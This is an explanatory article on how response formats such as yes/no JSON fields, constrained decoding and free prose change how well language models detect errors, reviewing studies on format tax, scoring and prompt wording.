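# How response format can hide what a language model knows: yes/no verdicts and free-form explanations in error detection

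## How a model is asked whether a text contains an error

Error detection is the task of deciding whether a text, proof, program or answer contains an error, and where. Researchers and companies now use large language models to check students' solutions, scientific manuscripts and the output of other models. How well a model does depends partly on the response format, the form its answer must take. A model may answer that a text is sound when it has to fill in a yes/no field, but describe the error in the same text when a user invites it to comment freely.

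An invented example shows the pattern. Take this passage:

> The clinic gave the new ointment to 40 patients. Within a week 30 of them had recovered, a recovery rate of 85 per cent.

Suppose a passage gives the wrong percentage for thirty out of forty, which is 75 per cent. One prompt might read: "Does this passage contain an error? Return only `{"has_error": true}` or `{"has_error": false}`." Another might read: "What do you make of this passage?" A model might return `{"has_error": false}` to the first prompt but give the correct rate of 75 per cent in response to the second.

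The "false" is a structured verdict, an answer confined to fixed fields or labels. The remark is a free-form response, an answer in ordinary prose. The error is a protocol-induced blind spot, meaning that the model misses it under one protocol and identifies it under another, given the same material. A protocol is everything about how someone tests a model, including the wording of the task, the response format, the decoding (how software picks each next piece of text), the room for reasoning and the scoring. The two ointment prompts differ in wording as well as format, since only one mentions errors, so the example cannot show by itself that the format caused the miss.

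### Why evaluations use a yes/no field

When a verdict is stored in a field, a program can use it to hold back a flawed document, send it to a human reviewer or add it to a count, without anyone having to read the model's answer. This is attractive when there are many verdicts to process. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, started with 37 models and five prompts as judges of other models' output, and drew on 534 entries that a human annotator had labelled. They needed verdicts that software could extract and compare with the labels. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had eight models check 237 physics solutions under several conditions, producing nearly 1,900 verdicts per condition.

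Descriptions of errors are harder to score than yes/no verdicts. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 83 scientific manuscripts with 91 errors that the original authors had acknowledged, and had models report the location and nature of each error they found. A second model, GPT-4.1, then judged whether each description matched a known error, so its mistakes can also affect the score.

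A drawback of structured scoring is that it usually ignores whatever the model wrote outside the verdict. In *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a test of whether formal mathematics in the Lean language matches its intended meaning, one format is a JSON object (a standard notation for named fields and their values) with reasons and a verdict. The scoring software takes the label only from the verdict field, so a model that correctly described a mismatch under "reasons" but gave "Correct" as its verdict would score as wrong.

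An answer can follow the required format and still be wrong. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), even models that followed the required structure more than 97 per cent of the time filled in 17 to 31 per cent of the values incorrectly. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026), a study of small models that turn customers' orders into machine-readable form, reports that JSON answers almost always parsed, so nearly all their mistakes were silent, meaning that the software accepted them without signalling a problem. The same happens when a model answers "false" about a text that contains an error.

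### The range of response formats

The formats in use run from free prose to a single word. The table applies each to the ointment passage; the answers are invented.

| Response format | A correct answer | What holds the model to the form |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | "The rate should be 75 per cent." | Nothing |
| Prose with a fixed closing sentence | The same remark, then "Therefore, the passage contains an error." | The prompt |
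| JSON requested in the prompt | {"has_error": true}, sometimes with stray text around it | The prompt |
| A provider's JSON mode | Valid JSON, though perhaps with other field names | The provider's software, for JSON syntax only |
| Constrained decoding | {"has_error": true}, with exactly the required fields | Software that forbids anything outside the schema |
| Bare label | "error" | The prompt, sometimes backed by software |

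Some prompts ask the model to explain its judgment in prose and then end with one of two fixed sentences. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) provides an early example. It introduced ReaLMistake, a benchmark of 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B that experts had marked as containing an error or not. The researchers gave the detecting model the original task and the response, and instructed it to explain first and end with "Therefore, the model response contains an error." or the same sentence with "no error". In another version, the options were "not valid" and "valid". The researchers also swapped the order of the options in each version, which made four prompts.

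Software scored the answers by looking for those phrases anywhere in the text. It did not check that the verdict came last, and weaker models often ignored that instruction, so a format that asks for reasoning before the verdict does not guarantee it. In one printed example, Mixtral 8x7B first stated that the response contained no error and then gave its reasons. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) still uses this type of format, with an explanation followed by a "Verdict:" line that gives the number of the faulty step, or -1 if there is none.

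A model asked for JSON only in the prompt may not comply. Biskupski and Kleber tried four formats on 15 harmless items and scored only whether the answers followed the format. Most models with at least 1.5 billion parameters could put a verdict in double brackets or include a valid JSON object somewhere in their answer. Few returned only JSON every time, and the instruction to put the verdict at the end gave inconsistent results. Those models are now old, but it still matters whether a prompt allows other text around the JSON, because without that text the model has no room to reason outside the fields.

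The has_error field appears in different response formats. Yeadon and colleagues required only a JSON object with four fields in this order: has_error (0 or 1), the number of the first false step, a probability from 0 to 100 that the solution contains an error, and a one-sentence reason. Language models write from left to right, so the verdict comes before the reason, and any checking has to happen before the verdict. Son and colleagues asked for a detailed walk through the paper first, then a has_error value and a list of errors. The difference most likely to matter is whether the model can work through the text in writing before it gives a verdict.

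Providers can also enforce the format of the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that the company's earlier JSON mode made valid JSON more reliable but did not guarantee a particular schema (a set of fields and permitted values). Structured Outputs added that guarantee through constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token (word or piece of a word) that would break the schema. In OpenAI's tests on complex schemas, its new model with this feature complied every time, while an older GPT-4 model complied less than 40 per cent of the time. The feature does not check whether an answer is correct, since "true" and "false" both fit the has_error schema.

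The most restrictive format is a bare label. One of the *LeanReviewBench* prompts requires the single word "aligned" or "misaligned", and the software rejects any answer containing anything else. *LiveK12Bench* (2026) has models examine a student's solution sentence by sentence and then output an error count and a 1 or 0 for each of three types of error.

The order from free prose to bare label is approximate because it combines how strictly the format is enforced with how much the model may write. For example, a strictly enforced schema can include a long analysis field, while a prompt that asks for only a label leaves no room for analysis, even though nothing enforces the request.

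### Structured responses and structured prompts

A structured response has fields to fill in. A structured prompt is a long, organised set of instructions, with headings, definitions, criteria or steps. Either can occur without the other. A page of detailed criteria can be followed by a request for free comments, and a one-line question can be followed by a request for JSON. The two tend to occur together because a schema needs explaining, and studies often don't separate them.

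*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) shows how much a model's score can depend on the way a format is requested. On hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 60 per cent with free-form reasoning, 51 per cent in the provider's JSON mode and 34 per cent when the prompt itself requested JSON through a schema of 1,774 characters. Comparing only the first and last scores would attribute to JSON a drop that mostly appeared with the long instructions, and the nine-point gap between free-form reasoning and JSON mode was not statistically significant. These figures come from solving problems and may not apply to finding errors in someone else's solution, but the same confusion of causes can easily arise in other tasks. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of text-in-image editing, a comparison with matched prompts attributed about half of an apparent format gap to the format, and the rest was consistent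 with differences in how the prompts framed the task.

Holding either the format or the wording fixed makes it possible to separate their effects. After testing formats, Biskupski and Kleber kept a single JSON response format and varied the judging prompt. Which prompt worked best depended heavily on the model. Kamoi and colleagues kept the explanation and the closing sentence and changed the wording. Models asked to "detect errors" found more of the flawed responses than when asked to "evaluate whether the response is valid", by about 17 points on average over 12 models, though the difference varied widely and was small for the strongest models. Because both studies held the format fixed for these comparisons, neither result comes from a change between prose and fields.

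### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Measuring how well a model detects errors requires two rates. The detection rate is the share of flawed items in which the model reports the error, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items in which it reports an error.

Suppose that a model checks 20 passages, 10 flawed and 10 sound. With the has_error field, it flags 4 of the flawed passages (a detection rate of 40 per cent) and 1 of the sound ones (a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent). When invited to comment freely, it objects to 8 of the flawed passages (80 per cent) and 5 of the sound ones (50 per cent). Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound passages left alone, is 0.65 in both cases, where chance is 0.5. The model objects more often in its comments and catches twice as many errors, but by this measure it is no better at telling flawed passages from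 sound ones.

Yeadon and colleagues tested eight models on 107 physics solutions that contained an error and 130 that did not. Without access to the correct answer, the models missed 38 per cent of the flawed solutions on average, and their mean balanced accuracy was 0.637. These figures imply that the models also wrongly flagged about 34 per cent of the error-free solutions, a rate that cannot be measured with a benchmark of only flawed texts.

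The rates also depend on what counts as reporting an error, and a lenient rule raises both. A program can read has_error directly, but with free comments someone has to decide whether "the figure might deserve a second look" reports an error, and whether a complaint about something else in a flawed passage counts as finding the flaw.

### What it means for a model to know about an error

To claim that a response format hides knowledge, researchers must define knowledge, which they can do operationally in at least three ways.

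In the most direct sense, a model knows about an error if it states the error under some prompt. The ointment example relies on this sense, but a model can meet this standard by luck. Son and colleagues ran each model eight times on every manuscript with the same prompt. OpenAI's o3 found 18.4 per cent of the known errors in a single run and 37.8 per cent in at least one of four runs, so repeating the same prompt was enough to turn up many errors that a single run missed. Only 6.1 per cent of the errors it reported matched a known one, and a model that raises many objections will sometimes hit a real fault by accident. These scores are out of date. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) estimates that a single model call would have caught more than half of the errors in a subset of the mathematics and computer science papers. But if a model's answers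 vary from run to run, one miss with a field and one hit in prose are still weak evidence that the format made the difference.

A model may also know about an error in the sense that it can pick the error out from alternatives. A tester can show it the ointment passage once with 75 per cent and once with 85 per cent, and ask which version is wrong. Because the model must choose one, a reluctance to report errors cannot affect the result, though guessing will succeed half the time. Choosing the faulty step in a numbered solution is a related test. The models that Yeadon and colleagues tested flagged about 62 per cent of the flawed solutions but correctly named the first false step in only 26 per cent, so in more than half of the solutions they correctly flagged, they named the wrong step or none. Some of those misses are debatable, because when the study's human reviewers and its AI reviewers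 both named a step, they agreed only about half the time.

Finally, a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text, may differ between flawed and sound texts. A researcher can test this by training a simple classifier on these numbers and trying it on new texts. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present somewhere in the network, but the model may still be unable to use it in an answer.

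A correct yes/no verdict does not by itself satisfy any of these senses. In one ReaLMistake item, GPT-4 had written a word problem about a runner and ignored several of the stated requirements, so the expert marked the response as containing an error. Llama 2 70B also concluded that the response contained an error, but its reason was that 12.8 kilometres per hour for 2.5 hours makes 3.2 kilometres. The correct distance is 32 kilometres, as GPT-4 had written, but a has_error field would still have counted Llama 2's verdict as correct.

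### Three explanations for a missed error

When a model returns "false" about a text whose error it describes elsewhere, there are three main explanations, and they can hold together.

1. The format hides knowledge. The model has the error available when it answers, in one of the senses above, and the field fails to convey it. In the ointment case the model would have registered that 30 out of 40 is 75 per cent and still have returned "false".
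2. The format weakens the reasoning that would have found the error. The model returns "false" because it never did the division. Here there is no knowledge to hide, and more room to work before the verdict should help even if the has_error field stays.
3. The format moves the reporting threshold, which is how much evidence of an error a model needs before it says there is one. The model has some doubt about the 85 per cent, enough for a remark in a comment and too little for a formal "true". A lower threshold would bring in more real errors and usually more false alarms with them.

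The second explanation does not mean that structure is harmful in general. *The Format Tax* (2026) describes a small model that did better on logic puzzles with JSON. In free prose, the model started with a table and filled it in too early, whereas the JSON template had a reasoning field that made it work through the constraints in order. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) compared JSON with free text in high-stakes decisions by eight models and found a difference of 0.2 percentage points, well within sampling noise. Neither study tested error detection.

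## The same error under a has_error field and in free text

The simplest test of the pattern in the ointment example would be to give one model the same flawed texts twice, once with a has_error field and once with a request for comments. A researcher could then count the errors that the model misses in the field but names in its comments. No published study seems to report these counts. A useful report would include the flawed texts, the model's name, both prompts in full, the number of repetitions and the false alarms on texts without errors.

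Yeadon and colleagues asked for a verdict in a has_error field in every condition of their experiment. They varied the information in the prompt rather than the response format. In one condition the prompt contained only the physics problem and the solution. In others it also included the correct final answer, either as an unverified hint or with an assurance that it was right.

The nearest comparison with item counts comes from code review. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) compared a structured review protocol of about 54 kilobytes (thousands of words) with a one-sentence prompt. Two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5, reviewed 13 flawed files with 16 known defects three times with each prompt, and seven repaired files once with each. The share of defects they found was 7.3 percentage points lower with the structured protocol (interval 1.0 to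 14.6 points). The researchers had fixed their decision rule in advance, and it did not cover an effect in that direction, so they recorded the result as "cannot decide". A protocol of that length also changes much more than the form of the answer, including what the model reads, what it looks for and how it conducts the review, so the result is better evidence about structured prompts than about structured responses.

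*The Hidden Cost of Structured Output* (Seth, 2026) gives a software vendor's anecdote about its own code reviewer, which missed a path-traversal flaw (one that lets a user's file name point outside the intended folder) under structured output. Often the reviewer had not fetched the second file that made the flaw obvious. The anecdote gives no counts and does not name the model.

In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), however, models reviewed hardware designs written as code and returned a JSON object with a verdict of "correct", "buggy" or "abstain". They rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct designs, the opposite of the has_error pattern. Filling in a has_error field is also a simple classification task, and *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that models classified better in JSON mode than in text. The accuracy losses that researchers have found on mathematics under JSON may therefore not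 extend to yes/no verdicts.

### A matched comparison from image editing

Without a direct test, *Mind the Gap*, the study of text-in-image editing, provides the most informative comparison of fields and prose. Each case consists of an image containing text and an instruction to change some of that text. The model has to work out what else in the image must then change. For example, if a poster shows a discount and the reduced price, changing the discount makes the price wrong. The study calls these requirements implicit constraints. Its 461 cases contain 776 constraints, involving prices, dates, shadows, reflections, typefaces and much else.

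Finding a constraint is like finding an error in that the model has to notice an inconsistency nobody has pointed out. But here the inconsistency would arise only if someone made the edit without changing anything else. Also, every case has at least one constraint to find, so there are no sound items on which to measure a false-alarm rate.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers. It counted a constraint as found only if the answer named the affected region, stated that it had to change and gave the right reason. The main measure is recall, the share of annotated constraints that a model found, which corresponds to a detection rate.

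In the main experiment, recall was 0.534 with the JSON prompt and 0.616 with the free-form prompt. Both prompts asked for the affected region, the type of constraint, the necessary update and the reason. But the JSON prompt also told the model to construct a graph, with extra entries for the edit and for relations between the affected regions, and to be "thorough but precise". The free-form prompt told it to identify every region that would need to change, including any the instruction didn't mention. The model might have found more constraints with the free-form prompt because it was told to search harder.

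The study therefore ran a stricter comparison that kept the images, models, system prompt and task description the same and changed only the final line about the output. One version asked for a JSON array with the four pieces of information as fields, and another asked for a Markdown table (plain text with columns separated by vertical bars) with the same four as columns. The free-form version read, "Describe each constraint clearly, making sure to cover all four aspects". All models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their answers. The prompt only requested JSON, so the results do not cover constrained decoding.

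| Response format | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL-Plus | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 0.411 | 0.502 | 0.549 | 0.706 | 0.542 |
| Markdown table | 0.430 | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.754 | 0.588 |
| Free form | 0.499 | 0.553 | 0.566 | 0.717 | 0.584 |
| Free form minus JSON | 0.087 | 0.052 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.042 |

The table gives recall averaged over cases. The last row uses unrounded scores, so it can differ by 0.001 from the result of subtracting the rows above. All four models had higher recall in free form than in JSON, but the gap was large only for GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, and tiny for Claude.

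When every constraint counts equally, the overall gap is 0.038. This figure comes from 3,089 paired decisions, each comparing whether the same model found the same constraint in JSON and in free form. The gap amounts to a net difference of about 117 more constraints found in free form. At least that many were found only in free form, and probably more, because some were likely found only in JSON and the study reports only the net difference.

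The gap was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the 3,089 pairs come from only 461 images, so they are not independent. The study also resampled whole cases for some of its main comparisons, which gave intervals of roughly ±0.03. If the format comparison is about as uncertain, the overall gap is probably real, but the gaps for Claude and Gemini could easily be due to chance.

The Markdown results count against the idea that fields hide knowledge. A table has the same four fields as the JSON array, yet models found as many constraints with it as in free form. Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 did best with the table, so having to sort their findings into fields can't have been the problem for them. JSON syntax may have distracted them from the search or led them to stop listing sooner, but the experiment can't show which. GPT-4o was the exception and did much better in free form than in either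 structured format.

### Why half of the larger gap remained

The matched gap of 0.042 accounts for about half of the 0.082 gap in the main experiment. *Mind the Gap* describes the rest as consistent with differences between the two original prompts' instructions.

The scores fit this reading. Models had almost the same recall with the original JSON prompt (0.534) as with the matched one (0.542). In free form, they scored 0.616 with the original prompt, which told them to look for every affected region, and 0.584 with the matched one. Matching the prompts therefore narrowed the gap mostly by lowering free-form recall, since the original free-form prompt had encouraged a wider search. But the study did not test the two framings with the format held fixed. It estimated the framing effect by subtraction, so the estimate also includes the effect of any other differences between the original prompts,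 such as the larger JSON schema.

"About half" is also an average over models that behaved very differently. For GPT-4o, the matched comparison accounts for 0.087 of a gap of 0.181. For Claude, it accounts for only 0.010 of 0.080, so nearly all of the gap comes from framing. For Qwen3, the matched gap of 0.052 is larger than the original gap of 0.028, so the original framing seems to have favoured JSON, if anything. Testing only one of these models could have led to any of three conclusions about how much format matters.

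### Better search or more suggestions

The higher recall in free form may come from longer lists. In the main experiment, models listed 7,594 constraints in JSON, of which 87.3 per cent were valid, and 12,701 in free form, of which 83.1 per cent were valid. Free form therefore produced 67 per cent more constraints and more than twice as many invalid ones. GPT-4o had the largest gap between formats and the largest drop in validity, from 84.2 to 73.1 per cent. The difference between formats looks at least partly like the result of a lower threshold for reporting a constraint. The study gives no such figures for the matched comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 0.038 difference there has the same cause.

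The extra suggestions were not much use in practice. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote editing plans for 60 cases with a total of 100 constraints to satisfy. Its plans covered 70 constraints without a list, 68 with its own free-form list and 99 with the correct list. According to the study, the invalid suggestions led to unnecessary edits and offset the benefit of the valid ones.

The scoring is another reason for caution. The judge was given only the first 2,000 characters of each answer, so a constraint near the end of a long answer could count as missed. The results also depend on the choice of judge. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the JSON answers 0.080 higher than answers to a simple, unguided prompt for free text, while a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-flash, scored the same JSON answers 0.083 lower than the unguided ones. This 0.163 difference between the judges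 is much larger than the format effect itself. The study reports only the first judge's scores for the matched comparison, so some of the gap there may come from how that judge scores JSON. A judge as strict on JSON as DeepSeek might well have produced a larger gap.

Even if the measured effect of format is real, it explains only a small part of what the models missed. In free form, they found only 58 per cent of the constraints on their own. When the prompt listed the true constraints and asked the models to check them, recall rose to 93.8 per cent. The models also rejected 90.5 per cent of the false constraints that the researchers planted in another version, so they could recognise most constraints once named and weren't merely agreeing with the list.

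One case changes the word "Love" to "Live" in three-dimensional letters, so the round shadow of the "o" has to become the narrow shadow of an "i". With the unguided prompt, the models could write freely but almost never mentioned the shadow. All four handled the shadow correctly when the list included it. Most of the knowledge that the models failed to use with JSON also went unused in prose.

### What a single flipped item proves

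If a model returns "false" in the has_error field for the ointment passage but then corrects the rate in a comment, it can state the error under at least one prompt. The first answer therefore doesn't show that the error was too hard for it, and a company that relies on the field would have good reason to test further. But the different answers don't prove that the field caused the model to miss the error.

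Chance alone can produce many flips. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of reporting a certain error in either format, and someone tries each format once, the probability of a miss in the field and a hit in prose is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. With 20 such errors, one would expect five flips in that direction and five in the other, even though the format has no effect. The probability of a flip in one direction is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of reporting the error, so even an error that the model reports 90 per cent of the time has a 9 per cent chance of producing one. Someone who tries a few dozen texts and publishes only the most striking result will therefore usually find a flip to publish, even if it is due to chance. Repeated sampling and paired tests can address this problem. Setting the temperature to 0 is not enough, because it only fixes one answer for each prompt, and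 a small change to the prompt can still change a borderline verdict.

Changing the wording or information in a prompt can also flip a verdict while the format stays the same. Yeadon and colleagues showed this with their has_error field. They gave seven models 82 flawed solutions with wrong final answers and said that each wrong answer was known to be correct. The models flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when the prompt gave the true answer, and 39 points less often than when it gave no answer.

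The researchers also tried the reverse with 50 error-free solutions. When the prompt presented a wrong answer that contradicted the solution as correct, the models flagged these solutions 58 percentage points more often. In 82.9 per cent of the newly flagged cases, they placed the supposed error at a step within the reasoning, where there was none. In a chat window demonstration, a user who already knows about the error may hint at it in the second prompt, and a model can respond by pointing to a specific fault whether or not the text has one.

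Inviting a model to comment may also lower its threshold for reporting an error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether models could tell when a clinical note had left out a fact from the consultation. They changed the wording, the answer format and the criteria, and combined several votes. These changes made the models flag more or fewer notes, but did not make them usefully better at separating incomplete notes from complete ones. A switch from "no problem" to "problem" would have seemed like an improvement to a tester who looked at only one incomplete note. The result applies mainly to omissions, since the models were much better at spotting added or altered facts.

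One can check for this by giving the model a correct version of the same text. If it also objects to the ointment passage when the rate is correctly given as 75 per cent, its objection to the flawed version is weaker evidence that it noticed the error. A precise correction is better evidence than a vague doubt, because a model that simply objects more often is unlikely to produce the right figure. Even so, the model may have worked out the right figure under both formats and treated the slip as too minor to set has_error to "true". In that case it knew about the error both times, and its threshold for reporting it changed.

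Sometimes the model's verdict is fine but the software fails to read it. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of recruitment tasks, the scoring software could decode only 298 of 872 JSON answers from MiniMax-M3 and gave the rest no credit for their verdicts. A simpler text search found a single clear verdict in all 872, and 611 were right. The same problem can occur with free text. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much one judge model's verdicts vary, could not extract about 24 per cent of verdicts from free text, largely because a fault cut answers short. With an enforced schema, extraction almost never failed. Anyone who reports a flip should therefore read the raw answers first.

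A contradiction within one answer is stronger evidence than a difference between two answers. *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, has a category for answers whose written reasoning and structured field give different conclusions. Both come from the same prompt and run, so neither a change in wording nor random variation between runs can explain the mismatch.

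## What a request for JSON costs in accuracy

If a model reasons worse when it has to answer in JSON, it may miss errors it would have found when answering in prose. Few researchers have tested this with flawed texts, but many have compared how often models solve mathematics and logic problems in the two formats. They call the accuracy lost in a prescribed format the format tax. Estimates range from zero to more than 25 percentage points, and researchers disagree about whether the loss comes from the instruction to use JSON or from the software that enforces it.

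### The dispute of 2024

*Let Me Speak Freely?* compared prose with JSON and two similar formats on five models. The researchers tried nine combinations of prompts for each format, so that the results would not depend on a single wording. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 77 per cent of the problems in prose, 49 per cent when the prompt specified a JSON schema and 30 per cent in the provider's JSON mode. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 89 per cent both in prose and when the prompt asked for JSON, but 48 per cent in JSON mode.

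JSON often improved accuracy on classification tasks. When Gemini chose among 49 diagnoses for a patient, it was right 42 per cent of the time in prose, 60 per cent when asked for JSON and 85 per cent in JSON mode. The researchers suggested that restricting the possible answers reduced mistakes in selecting one, which could also apply to a has_error field.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the reasoning results on behalf of .txt, which sells structured-generation software. He mainly objected that the prompts were unequal. In one puzzle, the model had to join the last letters of four names. The prose prompt specified the answer format, but the JSON-mode prompt just read "You must use the tool", without describing a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt also objected that a provider's JSON mode differs from constrained decoding, and that the researchers had used a second model to extract the answers.

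He reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with a prompt that showed the required fields and a matching example. With the format enforced, the model scored 78 per cent on GSM8K, 77 per cent on the last-letter puzzle and 44 per cent on a task about tracking shuffled objects, compared with 77, 73 and 41 per cent without enforcement. The scores were slightly higher with enforcement (by six questions out of 150 on the last-letter puzzle), whereas the original study found large losses.

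Castillo repeated the tests in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* in December 2024. He pointed out that Kurt's "unstructured" prompt had also asked for JSON on two of the three tasks, so Kurt had mostly measured the effect of enforcing a format that the model was already trying to use. Castillo changed the prompts to allow unstructured answers in ordinary prose, and Llama 3 8B still did about equally well in both formats.

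GPT-4o-mini gave a different result. Castillo found little difference between the formats on GSM8K or the last-letter puzzle, but on shuffled objects the model scored 95 per cent in prose and 90 per cent with an enforced schema. When he added three worked examples to each prompt, it scored 93 per cent in prose and 66 per cent with the schema.

Kurt was right about the prompts, and better ones removed most of the loss he set out to explain. He was also right about JSON mode. In the original researchers' later test of GPT-4o-mini, an enforced schema gave better results than JSON mode on all three reasoning tasks. But Kurt tested only one small model, which is too little to support his answer of "a clear no" to whether structured generation hurts performance.

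Kurt's complaint about using a second model to extract answers was weaker. On one stored set of last-letter answers in prose, measured accuracy was 35 per cent with a strict search pattern, 57 per cent with the second model and 61 per cent with Kurt's more flexible patterns. The second model had therefore not inflated the prose score, and had probably missed a few correct answers. Parsing was a bigger problem for the JSON answers. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 87 per cent in prose to 23 per cent with a JSON schema, but 60 per cent of those JSON answers had parsing errors.

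### How constrained decoding changes an answer

To say whether the instruction or the enforcement does the damage, one has to know what enforcement does. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding then adds three steps:

1. The software works out which tokens the schema allows next, given the text so far.
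2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks the next token from them.

An allowed token *x* with original probability *p*(*x*) has the new probability *p*(*x*)/*S*, where *S* is the sum of the original probabilities of all allowed tokens.

Suppose the software has already written `{"has_error": ` for the ointment passage, and the model gives "false" a probability of 0.10 and "true" 0.05 (these numbers are invented). The other 0.85 belongs to tokens that would begin a prose answer, such as "Let" or "First". The schema forbids these, so *S* is 0.15. The new probability of "false" is 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, and that of "true" is 0.33. If the software always picks the most probable token, the answer will be "false" every time.

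The constraint removed the model's chance to start in prose and do the division. It did not introduce a preference for "false", which is twice as probable as "true" both with and without the constraint. Suppose 80 per cent of the prose answers would have ended by reporting the error. The model would then report it with a probability of 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.73, without the constraint and 0.33 with it. A miss of this kind is a case of weakened reasoning, because the model answers before working out the correct rate.

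Asking for JSON in the prompt can lower accuracy as much as constraining the output to JSON. If the prompt demands JSON so firmly that "false" has a probability of 0.66, "true" 0.33 and prose only 0.01, adding the constraint changes almost nothing, because the prompt has already made the model just as likely to miss the error. The loss researchers attribute to the constraint therefore depends on how strongly the prompt already steers the model towards JSON.

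Constrained decoding may also reduce accuracy because it checks only whether the next token is allowed, not how likely the model is to complete a valid answer after it. Suppose the model gives "true" a probability of 0.05 and "false" 0.10. After "true" it would finish with valid JSON 90 per cent of the time, but after "false" only 30 per cent of the time, because it tends to add a comment that the schema forbids. Among complete valid answers, "true" would then have a weight of 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 and "false" 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, so the probability of "true" would be 0.60. Constrained decoding gives it 0.33. Calculating the exact probabilities over complete answers is impractical, so researchers have developed approximations, but these can recover only the part of the accuracy loss that comes from the constraint.

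### Whether the instruction or the constraint causes the loss

Two studies from 2026 measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it, and they reached opposite conclusions. Both compared accuracy when the model answers in prose, when the prompt requests a format, and when software also enforces that format. The drop from prose to the requested format is due to the instruction, and any further drop is due to the constraint.

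*The Format Tax* attributes most of the loss in accuracy to the instruction to use a format. It tested six open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The models did not have a separate thinking phase. On average, they answered 61.5 per cent of the questions correctly in prose, 57.3 per cent when the prompt requested a format and 55.7 per cent when software enforced it. The instruction therefore lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Enforcement raised the share of answers in the correct format from 56 to 92 per cent with only that small further loss, so the average under the instruction alone did not depend much on models ignoring the format.

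Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, attributes most of the loss to enforcing JSON. He tested three open-weight models on a 200-problem version of GSM8K, also with thinking disabled, and ran each condition with five random seeds. Requesting JSON raised the scores of two models and lowered the third's by 3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. He describes the gpt-oss figure as noisier than the others.

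The table shows these results beside those that *The Format Tax* reports for JSON on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Source | Model | Free prose | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma, GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |
| *The Format Tax*, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 74.9 | 68.4 |
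| | Qwen3-32B | 84.4 | 77.6 | 71.7 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 90.5 | 84.2 | 80.7 |
| | Olmo 3.1 32B | 91.4 | 86.7 | 87.5 |
| | SmolLM3 3B | 67.4 | 55.5 | 44.6 |
| | Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.7 | 70.7 | 70.8 |

The disagreement is smaller for JSON on MATH-500 than in the overall averages. Across the six models tested, asking for JSON lowered accuracy by an average of 6.6 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 4.3. For four of the models, the further drop was between 3.5 and 10.9 points. Enforcing a format looks nearly harmless in the overall averages partly because they include other formats and tasks, and on some of these it had little effect or even helped.

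Qwen3-8B appears in both works. Requesting JSON lowered its accuracy by 9 points on competition problems and raised it by 4 points on grade-school ones. The difference in difficulty is a likely reason, because a model can skip some of its working on problems that are easy for it. But the prompts, schemas and scoring also differed, so the comparison can't establish that difficulty is the cause.

Llama 3.1 8B's 25-point loss is harder to explain. Kurt and Castillo enforced JSON on Llama 3 8B, its immediate predecessor, and found almost no loss on GSM8K. Their schemas had a field for reasoning, and they showed the model in the prompt what to put there. Verma does not specify the fields in his schema. It probably left some room for reasoning, since Qwen3-8B could hardly have solved 94 per cent of the problems without any. Llama may have used that room less.

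A model's familiarity with a format also seems to matter. GPT-5.4 nano, a closed model (available only through its provider) tested in *The Format Tax*, did slightly better on MATH-500 with enforced JSON than in prose, but lost 59 points with enforced XML. In XML, it often filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as a statement that it would now solve the problem, and then stopped. The researchers suspect that its training for structured output focused on JSON.

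### Schema size and difficulty

In *The Format Tax*, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost no accuracy on average when the prompt requested a format. The only other closed model tested, the older GPT-5 nano, lost about 5 points. But newer models may still have the problem, since Claude Haiku 4.5 did very badly with JSON in another experiment.

*Capacity, Not Format* tested Haiku on the hardest problems from a competition mathematics set. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent in prose to 53 per cent with the long schema that had also lowered GPT-4o-mini's score. That schema required the model to restate the problem, list the known values, describe its approach and verify each step, all in nested fields. The schema in *The Format Tax* had only two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer.

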